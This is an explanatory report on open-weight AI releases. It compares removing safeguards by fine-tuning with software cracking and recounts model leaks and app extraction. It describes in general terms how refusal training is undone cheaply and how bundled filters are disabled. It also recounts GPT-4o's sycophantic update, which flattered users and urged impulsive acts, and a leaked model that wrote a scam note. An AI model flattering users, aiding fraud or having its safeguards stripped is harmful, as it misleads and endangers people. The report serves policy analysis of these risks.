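# Releasing AI models to the public: copying, piracy and deliberate modification by users

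## What does a developer give up by handing over a copy of an AI system?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that computes with them. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces for any input. Some developers keep the weights on machines they control and let people use the model only through a service. These models are closed, while a model whose weights anyone may download is an open-weight model. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most releases leave out the training code and data.

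Anyone who has the model file, whether through publication, sale or a leak, can run the model, copy it and change it without asking the developer.

### Weights, running and fine-tuning

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an open-weight model named gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its size as 116.8 billion weights. OpenAI rounded most of them to 4.25 bits each, which shrinks the file to 60.8 GiB, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive.

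To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then puts the tokens through a long series of multiplications with the weights to produce a score for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory can run gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB. Bigger models need much more. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) pointed out that size alone keeps some people from running a model they are free to download. This is still true of the largest open-weight models, although people without the hardware can rent it from a cloud company.

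Training a model from scratch is far more expensive than running it. In pre-training, the longest stage, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how the model behaves. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

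Fine-tuning takes the finished weights and trains them a little further on a small set of chosen examples. It uses the same arithmetic as the original training but far less of it, because the model already has its language and knowledge. Cheaper variants leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues used one such variant, LoRA, to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore gets the result of the expensive original training for free and can cheaply redo the fine-tuning as they like.

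### Four forms of access

Developers can give people the model file, let them use the model without it, or choose something in between. The table lists four forms of release, ordered by how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of access | Who can watch use? | Who can ban a user? | Who can repair a fault? | Who can withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service run by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer |
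| Service that lets customers fine-tune | The developer, who also sees the training examples | The developer | The developer, though customers may have to redo their tuning | The developer, and the tuned versions go too |
| Program sold with the model inside | The seller, if the program reports back | The seller, if the program must check in online | The seller writes the update; the buyer installs it or does not | The seller can end sales, but copies that work offline go on working |
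| Weights free to download | Only the holder | Nobody | The developer can publish a new version; holders may ignore it | Nobody, once copies exist |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares an AI service run by its developer to consumer software in the cloud. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log requests, limit how many each user sends, and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to identify who is responsible, and bans the accounts, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The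 figure covers only the people Anthropic caught, and a banned user may return under another name. Nobody is in a position to make a comparable count for an open-weight model.

Some services also let customers fine-tune models. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on its own computers and keeps the altered weights. Microsoft screens the uploaded examples and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set level, then tests the tuned model before the customer can use it. Such checks irritate honest customers. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, one complains that the service rejected a data set a month after the customer had spent time and money on it. The checks also miss things. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes from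 this that restricting open weights does not fix the deeper weakness.

A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own service can later withdraw it. OpenAI is now winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting organisations new to the service on May 7, 2026, then shut out those that had not recently used a tuned model on July 2, and a further step is due on January 6, 2027. A developer cannot do the same for a model that people have downloaded. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) identified this as the main difference between hosted and downloadable models, since a provider can oversee fine-tuning on its own service but cannot restrict it on someone else's computer.

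Programs sold with the model inside them, such as phone apps or games that work offline, get less attention in writing on AI policy than the other forms. The weights are stored on the buyer's machine. The seller may use copy protection, meaning technical measures that tie the software to a paying user or an approved machine, and may make the program check in online from time to time. The seller keeps some control only while these measures work. A buyer who defeats them has roughly what a downloader has, but without the licence.

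### A fault in GPT-4o, and the same fault in a download

An OpenAI update from April 2025 shows why the right-hand columns of the table matter in practice. The company began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

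OpenAI's tests before the launch had not caught the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, although some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. The company saw the fault only once the model was in wide use, after two days of monitoring its own service. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

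*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Suppose gpt-oss-120b had the same fault. OpenAI would not see the conversations, so it would have to hear of the problem from others. It could not change the system prompt, because whoever runs a copy writes the prompt. It could publish corrected weights, but only some holders would switch, since others would never hear of the correction or would prefer the old version. Companies that had built products on the faulty model would pass the fault on to their customers until they updated.

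The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, notes that removing a model from the big hosting sites is a real barrier to many casual users. But a determined person can still find a copy that someone else stored or uploaded again. OpenAI's model card says that once the weights are out, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as having "no undo button".

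After release, a developer can learn only indirectly how people use and alter the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, suggests studying abuse of comparable hosted models and tracking the altered versions that people post publicly. It acknowledges that these methods leave a gap, and neither can detect private use on a private machine.

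### Safeguards around the model and safeguards inside it

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. What happens to a safeguard after the model is released depends on whether it is built into the model or separate from it. Many safeguards are separate programs and procedures. Filters check users' inputs and the model's outputs and block what looks dangerous. Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Accounts and identity checks link activity to a person. A service can also add a hidden mark to its output to show that a machine produced it.

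The safeguards around a hosted model run on the developer's machines, so they don't come with the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which is useful to a company building an honest product. But Casper and colleagues consider such tools trivial to disable, because whoever holds the weights decides which programs run on their own computer. OpenAI warns in its model card that businesses may need to add protections to match those in its hosted products.

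Other safeguards are in the model's weights, so every copy includes them. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss, training the models to decline a wide range of requests and filtering the pre-training text for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. It also cut several biology-related data sets to about half their size, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

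Safeguards trained into a model are copied along with it, but whoever holds the copy may be able to remove them. A model trained to refuse certain requests still has the knowledge to answer them, and further training can remove the refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. If the model lacks the knowledge, the holder has to find the material and either train the model on it or supply it with each question.

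Handing over a copy changes what a developer has to measure before release. The developer of a hosted service can sensibly test the model with its filters and monitoring on, because that is how users will encounter it. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model has to be considered as dangerous as a skilled, well-funded holder could make it. This seems right for the worst case but is a poor guide to the typical one. Many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove a safeguard, and for them the refusals keep working as the developer intended.

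### Who holds a copy, and who alters it

Most reasons for holding a copy of a model are ordinary. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines, so its confidential records never leave the building. A small company or university can use a system that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and can adapt it to a minority language or specialised trade that the big developers neglect. The model works without an internet connection and stays the same for as long as the holder wants, whereas the provider of a hosted service can change or retire a model that customers depend on. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which is necessary for some work on how models function, and outsiders can check the developer's claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights spread power more widely and leave fewer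 single points of failure.

Some people with a copy weaken its safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on even harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Others remove the safeguards on purpose, and their goals and budgets vary widely.

Some people are curious about what a model will produce without its refusals. They have a home computer and some free evenings, and they mostly download a version that someone else has altered. Others object to refusals, either because they believe the owner of a machine should decide what it will answer or because they have met too many refusals while writing fiction or asking about medicine. Some of these objectors are skilled developers, and one machine with good graphics processors is enough for much of what they do. Stripped models are copies whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, and people usually share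 them under the label "uncensored" or "abliterated". Casper and colleagues put the number of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands, but that number is little evidence of why people made them.

Researchers alter models to learn how safeguards fail, on budgets ranging from a student's to a large company's. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained internal versions of it for harmful biology and hacking to see how capable they became.

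Criminals want fraud, malicious software or abusive images, and will spend what the expected profit justifies. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Terrorists may want help with planning, propaganda or weapons. Their means are probably closer to those of curious users than to those of a company, so they would depend on altered copies that others had made. States can afford anything on this list, including training a model of their own. A copy saves them time and money, and lets them keep their activity secret from a foreign company that might be watching. That secrecy has some value, since the users whom Anthropic caught misusing its hosted models between December 2025 and August 2026 included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups, according to Ortutay's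 (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

Tse and colleagues sort people who might misuse a model into four tiers by their means alone. Ordinary users change no weights and rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to the developer's. Only the upper tiers can afford to alter the largest models, but this does much less to limit who can get an altered copy, because the work needs doing only once. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result, and an ordinary user can then download it, or use it through someone else's service if it is too large to run at home.

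## What does the history of pirated and cracked software show?

Software publishers have faced this problem since the first home computers. They sell copies to strangers, one skilled person (a cracker) removes the copy protection, and others copy the altered program (a crack). More than forty years of cracking show which protections lasted, how much publishers gained by delaying a crack, and which products pirates could not usefully copy.

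### From damaged disks to Denuvo

Early programs came on floppy disks, which anyone with a disk drive could duplicate. Publishers began adding flaws that an ordinary drive could read but not write, such as a deliberate error or an oddly formatted track. The program checked for the flaw when it started and stopped if the flaw was missing. Other companies soon sold copying programs that reproduced the flaws, and crackers removed the check. The protection hurt paying customers most, because they could not back up a disk that would eventually wear out.

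Makers of expensive professional software preferred the dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer and answers queries from the program. A dongle is much harder to duplicate than a disk, but customers disliked using one. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), reported that dongle-protected programs had lost sales to unprotected programs and hacked versions.

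Licence keys cost the publisher almost nothing. The buyer types in a string of letters and digits, which the program checks with an arithmetic test. Every copy of the program contains the test, so a cracker can study it and write a small program that produces valid keys. A buyer can also share a key with friends. Online activation limits this sharing. The program sends the key and a description of the computer to the publisher's server, which counts the machines using that key and returns an approval that works only on that computer. Microsoft brought online activation to a mass market with Windows XP in 2001. The server can reject a key that a thousand people are using, but the code that reads the approval still runs on the customer's computer.

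Denuvo, which has protected many big-budget PC games since 2014, makes that last step harder. Young jokes in *Denuvo and the Death of Piracy* that gamers cannot agree on whether it is copy protection or a wrapper that stops people tampering with other copy protection. Either way, it makes the game's code extremely tedious to analyse. A cracker who has taken one mechanism apart still faces hundreds of checks and false branches, according to Antipov's Russian explainer, *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*.

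### Why a check on the user's own machine can come off

Each of these checks ends in a yes-or-no decision, after which the computer either runs the product or shows an error message. Customers cannot see or change a check that runs on the publisher's server, but when it runs on their own computer, they can read its instructions, watch them run and change them. A cracker can alter the decision so that the product runs either way, or leave the program alone and feed it false information about the disk, the dongle or the machine.

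Biddle and colleagues wrote that tying a program firmly to one computer requires that the user cannot fake the machine's identity and that the code that checks it is hard to patch. They thought this was easier than protecting a film, because a film player must also keep a decryption key secret from its owner. Even so, they noted that crackers had broken every software copy protection system deployed up to then.

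Encrypting the program adds little protection. The processor can run only decrypted instructions, so the computer must at some point hold both the key and the decrypted program. The computer's owner can then access both unless special hardware prevents it.

Software is much harder to pirate when part of it stays on the publisher's servers. If an online game's world, opponents and saved progress are on those servers, a customer who removes the checks from their own copy still doesn't have them. Fans have sometimes written replacement servers, as they did for World of Warcraft. But they had to rebuild the missing parts, which takes far more work than disabling a check, and then keep up with the publisher's updates.

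### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

A cracker has to find a copy-protection check before removing it. Publishers would therefore like to obfuscate their programs, which means rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can understand them. Practical tools do this by making the code convoluted, and nobody can prove how long that will keep crackers from understanding it.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether any method of scrambling programs could come with a guarantee in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), first presented in 2001. Under the natural standard they set, the "virtual black box", anything someone can efficiently work out from the scrambled program they should also be able to work out from a sealed box containing it, by entering inputs and reading the outputs. They proved that no method can meet this standard for every program.

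The proof constructs a program that cannot be hidden, using two secret strings of *k* bits each, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can run C and D but can't see their code must guess α to get anything but zeros out of C. If *k* is 128, a single guess has about one chance in 3.4 × 10^38 of being right. D doesn't help, because it outputs 1 only for a program that already turns α into β. As far as this person can tell, C might always output zeros.

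Someone who has the code of both programs, however thoroughly scrambled, can give the code of C to D as input, and D outputs 1. Scrambling cannot prevent this, because the scrambled C must still do what C did. If C and D are joined into one program, its holder can learn something that no outside tester could. When programs have a fixed input size, the scrambled C may be too big to fit into D. Barak and colleagues solved this with a form of encryption that allows computing on encrypted bits. In the strongest version of the result, the holder can recover all of the original source code.

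Barak and colleagues' theorem rules out a general tool that a publisher could apply to any program and then trust completely, but it does not show that any particular licence check must fail. They call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open that some weaker kind of obfuscation could still protect software.

Later cryptographers pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Early constructions were very inefficient. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes one line of them whose output size grew with nearly the eleventh power of the program's size. An improvement cut this to the fifth power, so doubling a program's size still made its scrambled form 32 times larger. Cryptographers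 also broke earlier attempts, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2020). The theoretical breakthrough came in 2020, when Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* how to build such a scheme from four assumptions that cryptographers already trusted.

This kind of obfuscation is still a long way from practical use. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) make it more efficient but still describe it as "far from practical". Muraleedharan and colleagues needed obfuscation for their scheme but implemented the scheme without it, because the best known method added too much overhead. *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a PSE team trying to make obfuscation practical, sets a 2026 target of at least 64 bits of input, or about eight characters of text. By comparison, gpt-oss-120b accepts prompts many pages long.

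Even perfect obfuscation would not prevent copying, because an obfuscated program runs just as well for a pirate as for a buyer. To prevent copying, the publisher would still have to tie the program to a machine or a server.

### One break serves everyone

Biddle and colleagues used the word "darknet" for all the ways people pass copies to one another, from handing disks to friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users. If these assumptions hold, copy protection has to stop even the most capable user, because that user's copy will reach everyone else. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) shortened this to "break once, infringe anywhere".

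Someone who cracks copy protection may unlock a single work, or may find a method that unlocks every work with the same protection. The second is more damaging, and it happened to the encryption on DVDs. Code for decrypting them spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

The argument depends on distribution as much as on cracking. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that if people shared only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work well, because somebody in each group would have to break it again. If copies reached every interested person instantly, even sophisticated protection would be useless. Real networks fall in between. In 2002, a tiny fraction of the computers on the Gnutella file-sharing network supplied most of the files, which left copyright owners a small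 number of targets for legal action.

A short calculation shows how small each person's contribution can be. Suppose that three million people hold a copy of a program, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of publishing a cracked version. The chance that a particular holder does not is 0.999999. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself three million times, which is about 0.05. The chance that at least one does is therefore

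1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.95

or 95%. Three million is also roughly the number of monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, though one person or automated system may download a model many times. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the answer is sensitive to it. If each holder's chance were one in ten million, the result would be 26%. At one in a hundred thousand, a crack would be practically certain.

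The assumption of independence fails if a shared obstacle might stop every holder. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can break the protection, and that otherwise each holder has a two-in-a-million chance of breaking it. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of a crack falls to about 50%. If there is a 90% chance that nobody can break it, and each holder otherwise has a ten-in-a-million chance, the chance of a crack is only 10%. Differences in skill don't have this effect. If most holders have no chance and a few have a good one, the chance of a crack is at least as high as before, provided that the average stays the same.

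Cracking Denuvo, a copy-protection system for games, has depended more on a few crackers than on millions of users each having a small chance of success. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that pirates relied almost entirely on one cracker, known as voices38, until September 2026, when a second, 0xZeOn, returned with a crack of Far Cry 5. A separate group, DenuvOwO, had been using a method that leaves Denuvo in place and fools its checks from a layer beneath Windows. PCGURU's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026) explains that this method requires users to switch off some of Windows' own security, a risk many were unwilling to take.

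Legal action against one cracker can also affect others. In September, Denuvo sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). The cracking group DenuvOwO announced its end after Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, asked a court to help identify voices38 (Sobiraj, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, 2026). One member reportedly cited legal action as a concern (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026), so the suit seems to have helped stop the group. PCGURU found voices38 apparently unmoved by it.

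But people who face the same obstacle can also all get past it at once. Early in September, voices38 released five cracks together after a 21-day pause. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, took this as a sign that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. A crack by 0xZeOn brought the total to six games in about two days. The calculation therefore probably overstates the chance of an early break. It is a better guide to the long run, in which people keep trying and their tools improve.

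### What piracy costs and what a delay is worth

The best-known piracy figures come from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group of software companies. Its 2018 survey estimated that 37% of the software on the world's personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed, down from 39% in 2015 and 43% in 2013. The rate was 15% in the United States and 66% in China. The group put the commercial value of the unlicensed software at $46.3 billion.

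Researchers estimated the number of pirated copies indirectly. They used surveys to estimate how many programs an average computer holds, multiplied this by the number of computers, and subtracted the programs that people had obtained legally. An error in any of these numbers affects the estimated piracy rate. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported two doubts that experts had about the earlier surveys. The surveys covered only some countries and extended the results to the rest, and the loss estimates treated each pirated copy as a lost sale. Many people who take an expensive program for free would never have bought it. The surveys are reasonable evidence that piracy was common and varied widely between countries, but poor evidence of how much money it cost.

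William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, had a better way to measure the loss from piracy. He studied 86 games that used Denuvo copy protection on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and used user reviews and player counts to estimate sales, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. The games came out between September 2014 and December 2022. Crackers broke some almost at once and others much later. The study treats this timing as largely random, so it can compare the income of a cracked game with that of similar games that had not yet been cracked. Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that expensive and well-reviewed games were not cracked sooner than others, which lends the approach some support.

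A game protected by Denuvo, an anti-piracy system, lost about 20% of its total revenue if it was cracked in the first week, about 5% if it was cracked after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve, according to a study by Volckmann reported in WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* gives the study's overall estimate of the revenue that Denuvo protects as a mean of 15% and a median of 20%. A typical game has made most of its money by the twelfth week, so Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo with little loss of revenue and might win back customers who dislike it.

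These are estimates from indirect data. Since every game in the sample had Denuvo, they show what a publisher loses when the protection fails, not the net gain from using it. The net gain also depends on Denuvo's fee and on the sales lost because some buyers believe the software slows games down and avoid games that include it. Still, the design is much stronger than that of the trade group's surveys, because it doesn't require guessing how many pirates would have paid.

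In 2026, publishers could count on less time before their games were cracked. InternetUA reports that voices38 cracked Capcom's Pragmata in about a month. By Volckmann's figures, that would cost the publisher between 5% and 20% of its revenue. The protection on LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight failed almost as soon as the game appeared on Steam. However, most of the games in September's batch were older, and some publishers, including Square Enix, often remove Denuvo themselves about six months after launch to save the licence fee.

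### Hobbyists rebuild source code with AI

A finished game consists of processor instructions, which are very hard for people to read. Decompilation converts these into source code that a programmer can read and edit. Hobbyists do this to run old games on new machines, modify them, find glitches that help players finish faster, or preserve code that might otherwise disappear. The strictest form, matching decompilation, requires source code that compiles into exactly the original program.

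Matching decompilation of a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years, according to Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). By October 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work far quicker. Encounter found that, with human guidance and review, they followed complex directions well, used debugging information and wrote natural code. Matching decompilation suits AI particularly well because a computer can compare each attempt with the original and show exactly where it differs.

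On October 15 Encounter announced that decomp.dev was closing, saying AI had broken the community side of the decompilation hobby. People were taking volunteers' unfinished code, having AI complete it, and rushing out barely working versions. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects but kept tracking existing ones.

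Rebuilding an old game is easier than cracking a new one, because old games seldom contain code meant to frustrate analysis. These projects therefore do not show that AI can defeat Denuvo, but they do show that a skill only a few people had can become available to anyone with a subscription within a year or so. If AI did the same for cracking, every holder's chance of success would rise. In the earlier calculation, raising each holder's chance from one in ten million to one in a million raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 26% to 95%.

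### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Much of this history has no counterpart for open-weight models, because their developers give the file away without copy protection. Copy protection matters only for programs sold with a model inside, which crackers can attack like any other software. With an open-weight model, users remove the safeguards rather than copy protection.

The one-break argument applies well to deliberately modified models, because one stripped copy can serve everyone who downloads it. A one-in-a-million chance is probably too low an estimate here, since people have already made thousands of such models. Distribution is slower in one respect, because the largest models are too big for most home computers, while a pirated game runs on the same computer as a bought one.

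Cracking a game lets a pirate play the same game as the buyer, whereas stripping a model of its safeguards changes what the model will do. Its holder gets answers that the developer meant nobody to have. A crack is also fairly easy to check, because the game either runs or it doesn't. Someone who downloads a stripped model has no such simple test, because the model may still refuse some requests or give worse answers than the original.

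When a game's copy protection fails, the publisher loses its own sales, so it has a direct reason to pay for protection such as Denuvo and to remove it once most sales have been made. When someone uses an altered AI model for fraud, the victims suffer most of the harm. The model's developer still has reputational, legal and moral reasons to prevent misuse, but it has no measure of a safeguard's value as direct as weekly sales.

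The comparison between games and AI models is weakest when it comes to delay. Twelve weeks of protection can save almost all of a game's revenue, because most people who want a new game buy it early. But a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so three years later, and people who kept a copy can try again whenever better tools for altering it appear. Mortal Kombat 1 had been on sale since 2023 when voices38 released a crack for it in September 2026. By then the crack hardly mattered to the publisher, but an equally late one for a dangerous model could matter a great deal. Delay still has some value for AI because it gives defenders time to prepare, for instance by repairing software flaws that the model could find, and because newer models may make an old one's help unremarkable in a few years.

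Publishers can also tolerate much piracy. A company that loses 15% of its revenue may still do well, and Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with pirates on convenience and low cost instead of adding more security. AI companies can compete in a similar way for ordinary customers, most of whom will prefer a good hosted service to an altered model they have to run themselves. This won't attract people whom the service would refuse or ban. Deterring casual offenders still reduces the total harm from common crimes such as fraud, but one capable person may be enough to carry out the worst kinds of misuse.

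Hiding how the product works protects models even less than it protects games. A cracker has to understand at least the part of a program that checks whether the copy is authorized. Nobody fully understands what a large model's weights do, including the people who trained it, but this doesn't prevent users from modifying it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights automatically, so a user can remove refusals without knowing which weights produce them.

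Software that depends on a server has resisted copying best. A closed model is an extreme case, because customers receive only its answers and have no program to crack. But pirates can sometimes imitate a program instead of copying it. Koebler reports that AI-written imitations of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office appeared within days of each other in October 2026, and that they mostly worked. Small game developers complain of clones whose makers never looked at the original code. People can imitate a closed model in a similar way, called distillation, by training another model on its answers so that the new model gains some of the same abilities.

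## How do AI models get copied when their makers did not mean to share them?

A developer can lose control of a model without publishing it. Hackers may steal the weights, a trusted recipient may post them online, or a customer may extract them from a product. A rival can also imitate the model by distillation, which needs only its answers.

### Three leaks

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and generates images. On October 3, 2022, it launched a model for anime-style images, built from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Three days later, hackers attacked its server and released the model along with its training code. Anyone with a suitable computer could then make, for free, the same kind of images that NovelAI's customers were paying $10 to $25 a month to generate.

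The leaked model spread quickly in China, where people had had almost no access to image generators. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to measure such a model's effect on a market. Using 197,068 records from a large Chinese site where customers commission artists, they compared anime character paintings with wallpaper, which the leaked model could not produce. They report that the leak cut the average price of anime paintings by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These figures fit together as changes in natural logarithms (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57) but not as ordinary percentages, because a 64% price cut with 121% more orders would lower revenue by about 20%. If they are logarithmic changes, the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. Artists who had registered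 before the leak won 97% of the orders after it.

In a notice dated November 30, NovelAI's parent company asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a project that linked to the leaked model and contained some of the company's code, along with 23 copies of the project (Anlatan, 2022). The company had caught the same user once before. NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use. The announcement doesn't mention the leak, but this was probably the stolen model or a closely related one.

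Meta, which owns Facebook, intended to share its language model LLaMA only with researchers. It began taking applications on February 24, 2023, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and asked applicants to accept a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta could not end the sharing by asking one website to delete the file. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and said some people had tried to get around its approval process.

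In one of its takedown requests, dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project for downloading LLaMA, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 related projects. The project's owner objected that copyright did not cover the material, and GitHub then restored the project. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reported no known further legal action by Meta. Meta released later Llama models under a licence that allows much wider use.

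LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and it had few safeguards. In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that the model's spread had been predictable and its protections "seemingly minimal". They gave the example that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be from someone's son who was in trouble and needed money, while ChatGPT refused.

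The third leak came from a customer. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, which Meta had chosen to give away.

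The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best published model, in most early tests by users. The leaked copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy's source, but this did not stop people from running it. Mensch apparently left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not ask for the files to be taken down. Mistral had less reason to worry about the leak because it was already working on better models.

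None of the three companies recovered its model. Takedown requests might be more effective against copies of a very large model, because its users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA has pointed out. A copyright owner can write to a data-centre company but has no way of finding a copy on someone's home computer.

A more recent leak involved program code but no weights. In 2026 a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version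 stayed available.

### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps contain a small model, so every customer has a copy of its weights. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular Android apps from Google's store and two Chinese stores, and found models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of these, or 41%, the developer had not encrypted the model, so anyone who downloaded the app could easily take it. Apps in Google's store were the least likely to protect their models, with only 26% doing so, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

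Encryption offers limited protection here, as it does for other software, because the phone must decrypt the model to run it. According to the study's abstract, the researchers could extract models from 66% of the protected apps. The introduction gives a lower figure of 43%, or 347 protected apps, affected by the 18 distinct models they extracted. The researchers deliberately used simple tools, so a skilled attacker could probably extract models from more apps than either figure suggests.

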